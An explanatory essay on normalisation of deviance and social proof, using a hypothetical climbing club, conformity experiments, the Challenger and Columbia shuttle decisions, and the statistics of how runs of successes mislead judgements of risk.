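# Normalisation of deviance and social proof: why warnings from a few people fail to stop a risky practice from spreading

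## What the question is, and the terms needed to follow it

Normalisation of deviance is the gradual process by which a group comes to accept what it would once have treated as a danger sign. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase in a study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Social proof is a psychological term for treating the fact that others do something as evidence that it is right or safe.

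Normalisation of deviance and social proof both bear on the question of why warnings about a risky practice so often make no difference. The practice carries a small chance of great harm, and some members of the group, called warners in this report, say so plainly and early. Nobody refutes them, yet the practice continues and more people take it up.

### A climbing club

Suppose a climbing club has a rule that a second person must spend ten minutes checking every anchor before anyone hangs on the rope. One autumn, as it is getting dark, a party skips the check on an easy route. Three years later, most parties skip it on most routes. If climbing without the check kills one person every 2,000 climbs, and the club makes 200 such climbs a year, it has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through any given year without a death. If thirty clubs in the region climb the same way, they should expect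 about three deaths a year in total.

At the annual meeting one member, Ana, says that somebody is going to die. Five things can defeat her warning.

1. The standard has moved. Half the people in the room joined after the checks lapsed. To them an unchecked anchor is simply how the club climbs, and Ana seems to be proposing something new and slow.
2. Nothing has gone wrong yet. Members have hundreds of uneventful climbs behind them and count every one as evidence against her.
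3. Many others are doing it. The other clubs at the same cliff have stopped checking too, including some with better climbers, who presumably know what they are about.
4. Nobody hears the warner, or nobody weighs what she says. Ana may have told only her trip leader, who meant to raise it with the committee and forgot. Or the committee listens politely and asks her to prove that a particular anchor will fail, which she cannot do. It could as well have asked the others to show that the anchors will hold. Which side has to make its case is the burden of proof, and here it has landed on her.
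5. Stopping alone costs too much. A climber who insists on the check gets up fewer routes and runs short of partners. A club that brings the check back may lose members to the club next door, where they will climb on unchecked anchors anyway.

These obstacles call for different remedies. Accident figures from another country might persuade members who had trusted their own clean record, but they wouldn't help a club secretary who already believes Ana and is afraid of losing forty subscriptions. The obstacles also reinforce one another. Each season without an accident makes the old check look fussier, and each club that drops the check makes it more expensive for the others to keep.

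### What "deviance" means here

Vaughan uses "deviance" to mean departure from a standard, without the suggestion of misconduct the word carries in ordinary speech. The standard may be one the group itself used to hold or one that outsiders hold. Members may not notice the departure, and it need not break a rule. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, examined NASA's written procedures and concluded that the managers whom a presidential commission had accused of violations had followed them. Engineers and managers had reached a shared understanding of their situation that let them "carry on as if nothing were wrong" despite continuing evidence that something was. In an interview that Schneier quotes in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (2016), Vaughan says that outsiders see deviance that insiders have grown used to.

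Asking a group whether it is breaking its own rules is therefore a poor test. Ana's club may honestly answer no, because the committee removed the check from the handbook last year by a proper vote.

Other writers use the words differently. Schneier, a security specialist, describes people flagrantly violating procedure although everyone involved knows better, which is close to the opposite of what Vaughan found. Catino (2026), in *Inevitable violations*, reserves "organizational deviance" for intentionally breaking formal rules in ways that benefit the organisation. Of the three usages, only Vaughan's fits a group whose rules have changed along with its habits.

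But Vaughan's concept is vulnerable to hindsight. *System Effects*, Vaughan's later comparison of the two shuttle accidents, describes danger signals that were mixed, weak or routine when they arrived and looked unmistakable only afterwards. Once an accident has happened, almost any earlier decision can look like a departure from some standard, including one nobody held at the time. Calling a decision deviant therefore requires pointing to a standard that existed before the accident, such as the club's old handbook or a manufacturer's stated limit.

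### Two reasons for doing what others do

The psychologist Robert Cialdini popularised the idea of social proof in a best-selling 1984 book. The Mental Game's *Influence by Robert Cialdini* quotes him as saying that we see a behaviour as more correct "to the degree that we see others performing it". Copying others is often sensible. According to Academy 4SC's *Social Proof*, people who are unsure how to act assume that others know more and copy them, especially when the others are numerous or similar to themselves.

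Sherif studied this effect long before Cialdini's book. In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935), he sat people in a completely dark room, showed them a stationary point of light and asked how far it moved. The movement they saw was an illusion. Nineteen people judging alone each settled on a typical answer, ranging from about a third of an inch to more than nine and a half inches. When people sat together in twos and threes and called out their estimates, the answers drew together. In one pair, the two typical answers were 6.81 inches apart when the members judged alone and 0.34 inches apart by their third session together. People who had started in a group mostly kept its figure when they later judged alone. Nobody had better information than anyone else, and every figure above zero was wrong, so the agreement was not evidence that the group was right. A newcomer who learns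 in a group what a safe anchor looks like is in much the same position.

People also go along with a group because disagreeing is unpleasant. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) distinguished this normative influence from informational influence. Informational influence is influence to accept what one learns from another person as evidence about reality. Normative influence is influence to conform to another person's positive expectations, which are those that bring good feeling when met and estrangement when not. The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A person can say what the group wants to hear without believing it, or believe an opponent without wanting to please him.

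To separate them, Deutsch and Gerard had 101 students match the length of a line to one of three others. The task was easy, but on 24 of the 36 trials all the other participants appeared to give the same wrong answer. These answers came either from accomplices in the room or from lights on a panel that the experimenters controlled. The figures below are the average number of times a student went along with the error.

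| Condition | Errors |
|---|---|
| Face to face with the others | 7.08 |
| Alone in a booth, answering by button | 5.92 |
| In a booth, as a member of a team competing for a prize | 12.47 |
| Face to face, after first writing down one's own answer | 1.67 |

Students in teams made more than twice as many errors as students in booths who belonged to no team, even though the teams with the fewest errors won a pair of theatre tickets for each member. Seven of the fifteen students in teams mentioned, unprompted, a feeling of obligation to the others. Some social pressure probably remained in the booths too, because many students did not realise that their answers were anonymous, so the errors made there can't be attributed to informational influence alone.

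Writing an answer down first cut the errors by about three-quarters. Sherif found a similar effect. People who had formed their own estimate of the light before joining a group converged on the group's figure less closely than people who began in one. In both experiments, people were most influenced by the group when they met the question and the group's answer at the same time. Both used strangers and trivial stakes, so they don't show how strong the effect is among colleagues whose careers could be affected.

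This distinction affects how a warner can change what people do. BC Open Textbooks' *Influencing and Conforming* notes that informational influence normally changes what people privately believe, whereas people who conform to belong are seeking acceptance rather than knowledge. If members of the club skip the check because they assume other clubs have looked into it, Ana may persuade them by showing that no other club has. (This kind of copying can build into an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own information and copy those before them.) If they skip it because people dislike anyone who delays the group, they may already agree with her, and a secret ballot would help more than another set of figures.

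### The amoral calculator

Whenever people carry on after a warning, a simpler explanation is that they know the danger and accept it for the gain. Vaughan calls such people amoral calculators, a term from the regulation scholars Robert Kagan and John Scholz. An amoral calculator compares the expected penalty for breaking a rule with the expected profit, and breaks the rule if the profit is larger. The standard example is the Ford Pinto, which had a design flaw. An internal memo compared the cost of a redesign with the cost of the deaths expected without one, at $200,000 a life, and Ford went ahead with production.

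Vaughan recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* expecting to find "amoral, calculating managers" at NASA, as the commission's report had suggested, but finding otherwise in the original documents in the National Archives. The limited evidence from elsewhere points the same way. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed careful weighing of costs and benefits. Public bodies have no profits to weigh, however, so the sample may favour Vaughan's view. Vaughan grants that amoral calculators exist, and some cases fall in between. Executives in a famous price-fixing conspiracy knew that they were breaking the law but still saw their behaviour as normal, because the whole industry did it.

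Telling the two apart matters because they respond to different things. The threat of a fine can stop a calculator, but it has little effect on people who see nothing wrong in what they do, because they never consider it. A calculator learns nothing new from a warning, while people who have drifted might learn a great deal if it reached them and they took it seriously.

The calculator is easily confused with the competitor who believes the warning and would gladly stop if everyone stopped, but continues because stopping alone would mean losing a great deal without reducing the danger. From outside, the two behave identically. Fining one such competitor does not address the problem, which is what the others will do.

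### Frontier developers and their race

That competitor matters most in artificial intelligence. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the best known. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial competition among a handful of these companies, as well as strategic rivalry between the United States and China. People call this a race because being first brings so much money and standing, and because a company that stops to run more tests does not stop the others. Barkett and colleagues argue that the burden of proof has already moved as it did in Ana's club, so those who want caution must overcome those who want speed. They reason largely by analogy from three industrial disasters, and acknowledge that such cases show how the process works but not how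 often it ends in failure.

### When the warner is wrong

Ana may be mistaken. Perhaps the club now climbs on modern steel bolts in which a second look almost never finds a fault, and perhaps the ten minutes spent on each check left parties descending after dark, when people do get hurt. In that case, the club dropped the check because it had learned that checking added more risk than it removed.

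Sometimes the problem is a rule that workers can't follow and still do their job. Catino recounts how British Rail forbade shunters, the workers who couple wagons together, to stand between two wagons while either was moving. On many wagons the couplings were too short to connect unless the shunter stood there as the wagons eased together. Shunters broke the rule to do their job, and some of them died. Sternly reminding them of the rule would not have removed the need to break it.

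Organisations that do risky work also receive more warnings than they can act on, so they have to sort them. According to Vaughan, NASA stopped flying for problems that clearly threatened to bring a shuttle down, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, but did not treat ambiguous problems, which the shuttle seemed to withstand, the same way. So a group that receives a warning and changes nothing has not necessarily failed. Later events may not show whether it did. On the invented figures, Ana's club would have a better than one-in-three chance of going ten years without a death even if she were right about everything, and a death in the first year could still come from a practice that was worth its risk. It is fairer to judge the club by what its members could have known on the evening of the meeting, whether anyone with the power to decide examined Ana's reasons, and what evidence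 would have been enough to change their minds.

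## How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing the seven people on board. The presidential commission that investigated, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the accident to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where the seals failed to hold in hot gas. Engineers had known since 1977 that the joint did not behave as designed, and more than half of the 24 earlier flights had come back with signs of gas or heat on a booster seal. The Commission obtained the internal memos, which Vaughan later studied, and questioned the people who wrote and received them, so one can trace how the standard for acceptable seal damage changed from flight to flight.

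### What the seals were for

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with fuel. Where two cases met, a tongue on one rim fitted into a groove on the other, and two rubber O-rings around the booster sealed the gap. Engineers called these field joints because crews assembled them at the launch site. A layer of putty lay between the rings and the burning fuel.

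At ignition, the rising pressure was meant to push on the putty and compress the air behind it, forcing the primary ring into the gap. Hot gas was never supposed to touch the ring. If the primary ring failed, the pressure would push the secondary ring behind it into place.

In 1977 Thiokol pumped water into a rocket motor case at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The designers had calculated that pressure would tighten the joint, but the tongue and groove bent apart by as much as 0.052 inches. Engineers called this joint rotation. Because of it, the rubber rings had to spring outwards in a fraction of a second to follow the moving metal, and the secondary ring might lose contact.

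Thiokol's engineers did not expect the movement to cause serious trouble, but Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, did. In October 1977 he called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed. The first, in January 1978, warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The second, a year later, objected that the joint made the ring work in a way that violated industry and government practice. The Presidential Commission found no reply to either. In February 1979 Ray took the test data to two O-ring manufacturers, and staff at one of them thought NASA was requiring more of the ring than its makers had intended. These objections show that a written standard existed years before the accident and that NASA's own engineers had pointed out the departure from it.

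### Five years of damage

In November 1980 NASA placed the joint in category 1R, for parts that had a backup but whose total failure could destroy the shuttle. A year later, on the second shuttle flight, a primary ring about 0.28 inches thick eroded by 0.053 inches. This was the deepest erosion anyone ever found on a primary ring in a recovered field joint.

In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall dropped the R, for "redundant", from the joint's criticality rating. Its managers now accepted Ray's conclusion from years earlier that nobody could count on the secondary ring once the motor passed 40 per cent of its maximum pressure. Shuttle rules required a backup for a part like this, so managers signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several of them still thought of the joint as having two working seals. Glynn Lunney, who took part in the approval, testified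 that he had assumed "there really would be redundancy most of the time".

Before each launch, NASA held a series of meetings called the Flight Readiness Review. The contractor certified its own part of the shuttle, Marshall's managers examined the certification, and the results went up through the Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters in Washington. The table covers the seals' history in these reviews. It includes the field joints and the nozzle joint, which connected the booster to its exhaust nozzle and also had two rings.

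| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Why the next flights went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion on a field-joint primary ring | Nobody raised it at the next flight's review |
| February 1984 | Erosion on one field-joint and one nozzle primary ring | Analysts calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in the laboratory |
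| January 1985 | Hot gas past the primary rings of two field joints, and heat on a secondary ring for the first time | Exposure to gas was brief, and there was a second ring |
| April 1985 | A nozzle primary ring that never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; its secondary ring lost 0.032 inches | Engineers blamed a weak leak test and raised the test pressure |
| October 1985 | Erosion in a nozzle joint and gas past two field-joint rings | Nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight |

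In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, Vaughan (2015) describes this history as a repeating five-step cycle: a sign of danger appears, officials formally recognise it, engineers review the evidence, officials accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. The damage of February 1984 went through all five steps. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall gave the problem a tracking number. Analysts compared the worst erosion they thought possible, 0.090 inches, with the 0.095 inches that a ring had survived in a test. Headquarters approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The cycle began again when that flight, in April 1984, came back with more erosion on a nozzle ring and signs of heat on a field-joint ring.

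The engineers did real analysis and backed it with laboratory tests. They first asked why gas was reaching the ring at all, but by 1984 the reviews were about how much of the ring could burn away before it leaked. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, agreed under questioning that nobody had originally expected any erosion and that its first appearance was a bad sign. He also agreed that when erosion exceeded the expected maximum, the project decided it could tolerate that too.

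The safety margin depended on which figures were used. Mulloy told the Commission that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, and that the worst loss in a field joint had been 0.053 inches, a margin of about two and a half times. One of his questioners pointed out that earlier reviews had approved flights on a predicted maximum loss of 0.090 inches against a tested limit of 0.095, a margin of about 5 per cent.

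After the April 1985 flight, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which formally meant the problem had to be dealt with before flying. He then waived it for every flight, six times in a row before Challenger. By his account, a constraint required him to show at each review that the latest damage was "within our experience base". Marshall's 1980 definition was stricter, requiring either a solution or good reason to conclude that the problem would not occur on the coming flight. Under Mulloy's reading, each flight that returned safely with a damaged seal made the next damaged seal easier to accept. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after the loss of a second shuttle, compares the experience base to "an elastic waistband".

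One of the remedies, a stronger leak test, made the damage more frequent. To check that a ring was seated, crews blew air into the joint between the two rings. At low pressure the putty could hold the air in and hide a bad ring, so Thiokol recommended raising the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, and at ignition those holes focused hot gas on the ring. Field joints had shown one problem in the first nine flights, but after the change they had problems on more than half of flights. As the pressure was raised, the share of flights with nozzle-joint damage rose from 12 per cent to 56 and then to 88. Mulloy and Thiokol's Brian Russell testified that they knew about the connection. They had judged that a ring nobody had properly tested was the greater danger.

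By the summer of 1985 some engineers no longer accepted the reasoning. Thiokol had squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then drawn the plates apart at the speed a real joint opens. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to the company's head of engineering on 31 July that the damage seen in April could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order" if it happened again in a field joint. In August, Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters in detail and described the lack of a good secondary seal as "most critical", but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Thiokol set up a task force to redesign the seal, but in October Robert Ebeling, one of its managers, opened a progress report with "HELP!"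 and complained of constant delays.

In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the seal problem in its tracking system, although the redesign was unfinished. Russell's reason was "Because I was asked to do it". Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger flew. Mulloy later called the closure a mistake.

### Three causes

Vaughan names three causes for the drift. The first is a set of beliefs that the engineers and managers responsible for the joint developed together. Each decision to fly relied on earlier ones that colleagues they respected had signed. Michael Weeks, who approved the 1983 waiver at headquarters, recalled the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Nearly every part of the shuttle was experimental and came back with some fault, so finding one did not by itself alarm anyone.

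These beliefs might not have lasted without support from outside the group. In a passage quoted in Goodreads' *The Challenger Launch Decision Quotes*, Vaughan writes that the group's commitment to its own past decisions is "insufficient to explain the normalization of deviance". The second cause is what she calls the culture of production, meaning the schedules, budgets and engineering rules that NASA and its contractors took for granted. SuperSummary quotes her as writing that, within this culture, compromises between cost, schedule and safety were "normal and non-deviant for managers and engineers alike". NASA had promised Congress and the White House a vehicle that would fly routinely and cheaply, and engineers worked on a permanent repair while launches continued. The engineers also shared a professional rule that an argument needed numbers, which was sound for ordinary reviews but put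 anyone with an early, poorly measured worry at a disadvantage.

The third cause is structural secrecy, the way that division of labour and hierarchy keep safety information from the people who decide. After the cold launch of January 1985, Marshall's shuttle managers saw an 18-page analysis of the damage that listed low temperature as a factor. Nine days later, the headquarters review covered the subject in one chart that did not mention temperature. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston, later searched the records and found that the booster project had come to accept erosion and stopped classing it as an anomaly, so nobody logged it in the system that would have brought it to his office.

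Secrecy of this kind only partly explains why headquarters failed to act. The August 1985 briefing included the whole history of erosion, and the Presidential Commission judged it detailed enough to require action before the next flight. But the people who knew the joint best also recommended that flights continue.

### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Ebeling learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida would fall far below freezing overnight. He called together Boisjoly and other engineers, who were worried because the coldest launch so far, with the joint at 53°F (12°C), had produced the worst leakage past a field-joint ring. A short conference call followed at 5.45 p.m., Florida time. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised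 some questions that needed looking into. They arranged a fuller discussion for that evening.

The teleconference began at about 8.45 p.m. and linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. According to testimony before the Presidential Commission, Thiokol's engineers went through charts they had assembled in a few hours, some by hand. Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the rubber and thicken the grease around it, so the primary ring would take longer to seal. He compared it to pushing a brick into a crack where a sponge should go. The delay mattered because the secondary ring was a dependable backup only for the first 170 thousandths of a second. After that, the joint might have opened too far for it to work.

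Boisjoly's evidence came from the 53°F flight, after which he had seen grease blackened by soot between the rings, over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around the two damaged joints. Someone on the line objected that gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked far more, but he could not quantify his concern when others asked him to. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then presented the company's recommendation not to launch with the joint below 53°F.

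Mulloy asked for the view of Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme. Kilminster said that he could not recommend launching against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said that Thiokol's reasoning appalled him, but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy disputed the data. Others recalled him asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He did not deny saying something like this, but said that his point was serious. Thiokol, he argued, was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and such a limit might ground the shuttle until spring. He had some evidence on his side, including two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, although these tests used a special rig rather than a real joint.

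At about 10.30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol muted its line for half an hour. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint for the managers again but stopped when he saw that he was not persuading them. Boisjoly showed them the photographs of the soot, then gave up too. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said that they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers. They argued that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the previous worst case and still seal, and that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary one failed to seal.

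Kilminster came back on the line at about 11 p.m. and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke. In Florida, Thiokol's representative, Allan McDonald, kept arguing. He said the forecast was below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for, and that he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. Mulloy held that the 40°F limit applied to the bulk of the fuel, which stays warm for days. Shortly before midnight, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters. They did not mention the seals, because they regarded the question as settled at their level. The director of the Marshall centre later said he would have objected if he had known that Thiokol's engineers were nearly unanimous.

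Lund told the inquiry why he had changed his mind. In previous reviews, he said, Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening he and his colleagues were trying to show that the motor would fail, and "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". He did not notice the reversal until several days later, though Boisjoly had noticed it during the meeting. Neither of them described anyone announcing a new rule. NASA and Thiokol had formally judged the joint safe enough for five years, so an engineer who doubted it now had to overturn that finding. The tests that might have overturned it had been delayed for most of a year by a lack of money and attention.

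### The flights left off the chart

The participants had better evidence than they used. On the night of the conference, they compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged seals, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no visible pattern. The Commission later included the undamaged flights, which revealed a link between cold and damage. Field joints were damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. (One of the 20 should not really count, because its boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.) If the seven damaged flights had fallen at random among the 23 with known results, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest is about one in 250.

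A later statistical analysis of those 23 flights found strong evidence of a temperature effect. It estimated at least a 13 per cent chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F, the joint's temperature at launch, compared with about 2 per cent if NASA had waited for 60°F. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports the statistician Edward Tufte's view that a chart of all the flights would probably have changed the decision to launch.

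That may be too confident. No shuttle had flown with its joints colder than 53°F, so any estimate for 31°F extends the curve far past the data, and Marshall's managers were already demanding firmer numbers than Thiokol had. The pattern is also much weaker if one counts the nozzle joints, since about half of the warm flights had signs of heat or gas on at least one seal. The full chart would still have given Boisjoly the quantitative argument he lacked. Thiokol had suggested at the first conference that NASA wait until noon or the afternoon, so acting on a one-in-eight risk might have delayed the launch by less than a day.

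### Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle after accepting a different kind of damage. During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The wing failed when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, and another crew of seven died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described the resemblance to Challenger in a chapter of its report titled "History As Cause".

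The shuttle's design did not allow for foam strikes. But NASA had expected some damage to the heat-resistant tiles from the start and had budgeted for replacing them, so engineers came to treat foam as a maintenance expense. Foam had come off the tank's left bipod ramp on about 10 per cent of the flights for which pictures exist. Managers called a problem "in-family" if it resembled earlier ones. When a large piece of foam struck a booster in October 2002, they did not classify it as an in-flight anomaly, although they had done so for previous losses from the ramp. They set a deadline for dealing with it, then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

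While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", which they could hardly do without the photographs. Like the Thiokol engineers, they had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, and they too said nothing when the chair of the key meeting asked for further comments. But foam loss had become so ordinary that hardly anyone was warning about it, and the Board found no trail of increasingly worried memos like the one booster engineers had left before 1986.

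The chapter supports Vaughan's theory less strongly than it seems to, because Vaughan largely wrote it, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes. It also gets one fact about Challenger backwards, stating that NASA downgraded the joint from category 1 to 1R, when the dated documents show the opposite. Still, the events it describes come from NASA's own records, and they show NASA repeating a pattern that it had studied closely and tried to correct.

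### Rival explanations

Before Vaughan's book, the leading explanation for Challenger was groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the tendency of close-knit groups to put harmony ahead of solving a problem. According to Astronomy, social scientists matched Janis's symptoms, which include overconfidence and self-censorship, to the launch decision. Groupthink fits the silence at the end of the conference but little else about that evening, since Thiokol opened by opposing its most important customer and the two sides argued for about two hours. The mood of a single meeting also cannot account for waivers and approvals that different groups of people had signed since 1983. The Columbia chapter in effect gives Vaughan's reply, which is that the engineers' difficulties were "political and organizational" as well as psychological.

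Marshall's power over Thiokol is a more serious rival explanation. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". On this account, a theory of gradual drift is not needed to explain why a contractor gave way to an angry client. Boisjoly felt the pressure and thought his managers felt it too. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had made much difference to him. In February 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported that NASA officials maintained they had rejected the first recommendation because the data "didn't hold together".

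Vaughan replies that the investigators misunderstood how NASA worked. Columbia Magazine reports that after reading the transcripts, Vaughan came to believe that the commissioners did not understand the managers' language. For example, a manager who waives a "launch constraint" six times looks reckless to an outsider, but Mulloy believed he was following the procedure by presenting the latest data at each review. Hardy also said he would not launch over the contractor's objection, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to override the engineers. And a manager coldly weighing costs should have feared losing a shuttle more than a day's delay.

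These points are good evidence that Marshall's managers believed the joint would hold, but they are less convincing about Thiokol's managers, who heard hardly any new evidence in their half-hour of private discussion apart from a reminder of an old test with a damaged ring. The engineers who knew most about the seals still objected when it ended. Pressure from a customer explains what happened in that discussion better than drift does. But drift explains why the customer was so confident, and why a company that had certified the seals before every previous flight found it so hard to argue that they were unsafe.

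### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the shuttle flights to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that a player knows the next shot may be fatal, while NASA's staff saw a series of small problems, each with a plausible explanation and often with several trouble-free flights in between. NASA was willing to stop flying for more obvious dangers, sometimes for months, which supports the Board's view.

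That is a fair defence against the charge of recklessness, but not against the charge that they departed from a standard. The evidence for the second charge predates the accident: a design under which no gas was supposed to reach the rings, Ray's memos, the loss of the 1R rating, and Marshall's definition of a launch constraint. Boisjoly also described the probable failure in writing six months before it happened. Hindsight is a bigger problem in judging the foam case, where there was a design requirement but hardly anyone was raising the issue.

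The choice of cases is harder to defend. Investigators look for drift after a disaster, and they are likely to find it in the records of any large engineering project. They seldom examine accepted faults that never hurt anyone, and the shuttle must have had a great many of these. The design of the shuttle's boosters came from the Titan III rocket. In March 1984 George Morefield, an engineer with another booster contractor, told Mulloy that gas had also routinely broken through the putty at a single point and reached the ring in test firings of the Titan motor. Titan's builders accepted this, and more than a thousand of its joints had flown without a failure. Morefield thought the shuttle's joint was more dangerous, and he was right. But engineers on both rockets had come to accept an unplanned gas path, so nobody could have predicted which rocket would fail from that acceptance alone.

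## Why a run of successes makes a risky practice look safe

A machine could easily complete 24 flights successfully while carrying a risk that few people would accept if they saw it written down. Yet two dozen successful flights, like those Mulloy cited on the night before Challenger's last launch, feel like proof that the machine works.

### What 24 clean flights can show

If each flight fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For a risk of one in 100 and 24 flights, the chance is 0.99^24, or about 79 per cent. So even if each shuttle flight had a one in 100 chance of killing the crew, the first 24 flights, up to January 1986, would probably have passed without a fatal accident.

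A run of successes also puts a rough upper limit on the risk. Statisticians commonly reject a value of p if it would have made the run less than 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − p)^24 = 0.05 gives a p of 0.117, so 24 clean flights are consistent with any risk up to about 12 per cent per flight. Dividing three by the number of flights gives nearly the same answer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*, NASA declared the shuttle "fully operational" after only four launches. By the same test, four clean flights cannot rule out a risk of one in two, and ruling out a risk of one in 100 takes 299 clean flights.

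Suppose a group thinks a practice is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to fail one time in 100. The group can update this belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. It multiplies the odds of danger by the probability of the evidence if the practice is dangerous, divided by the probability of the evidence if the practice is safe. A run of 24 successes is 79 per cent likely if the practice is dangerous and certain if it is safe. The odds of danger therefore fall from 1:1 to 0.79:1, which lowers the group's belief in danger from 50 to 44 per cent. It would take 293 successes in a row to lower that belief to 5 per cent, but a single failure would prove that the practice was not perfectly safe.

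The same 24 successes are much stronger evidence against a large risk than against a small one. In each row of this table, the group again starts out believing that the stated risk and perfect safety are equally likely.

| Risk per flight | Chance of 24 clean flights | Belief in the risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 7% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 49% |

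NASA could have started from the long record of other rockets instead of even odds. Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report, cites a count by the official responsible for range safety, who found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure a little below one in 100. NASA officials set this history aside, arguing that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

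NASA officials argued that the probability of a successful shuttle mission was necessarily very close to 1, and Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was or that it ought to be. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly one in 100, while managers put it at one in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Establishing their figure from flight experience alone would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss. The shuttle eventually made 135 flights and NASA lost two of them, or about one in 68, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

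### Learning the odds by experience

Few people do this arithmetic before deciding whether to skip a safety check. They go by what has happened to them so far. To test what difference that makes, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read a description of each gamble, with its odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press showed them one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could press as often as they liked, at no cost, before choosing one gamble to play for real money.

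One of the six problems resembles the choice between taking a tedious precaution and risking a rare accident. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a one-in-ten chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. The gamble attracted 36 per cent of those who read the odds and 72 per cent of those who learned by pressing buttons.

The students with buttons stopped early, after a median of 15 presses per problem, split about evenly between the two buttons. Someone who tries a gamble seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten. Across the six problems, 78 per cent of students met the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who met the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who met it at least as often as expected. Students also relied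 more on recent results. The second half of their presses predicted 75 per cent of their choices, and the first half only 59 per cent. This further reduces the influence of a rare event, because it is unlikely to have happened recently.

Experience didn't always lead to worse choices. When students could choose between 3 points for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4, 88 per cent of those with buttons took the gamble, which is better on average, but only 36 per cent of those who had read the odds did. People tend to give a small probability too much weight when they read about it and too little when they learn it from experience. Hertwig and colleagues use this to explain why parents and doctors disagree about vaccines. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccination, while the doctor has vaccinated many children and probably never seen it happen.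 Someone who warns about a risky practice is usually in the parent's position, describing a rare event to people who have not experienced it. Both sides can have the facts right and still disagree sharply, and the person giving the warning may be the one who gives the risk the wrong weight, by making too much of it.

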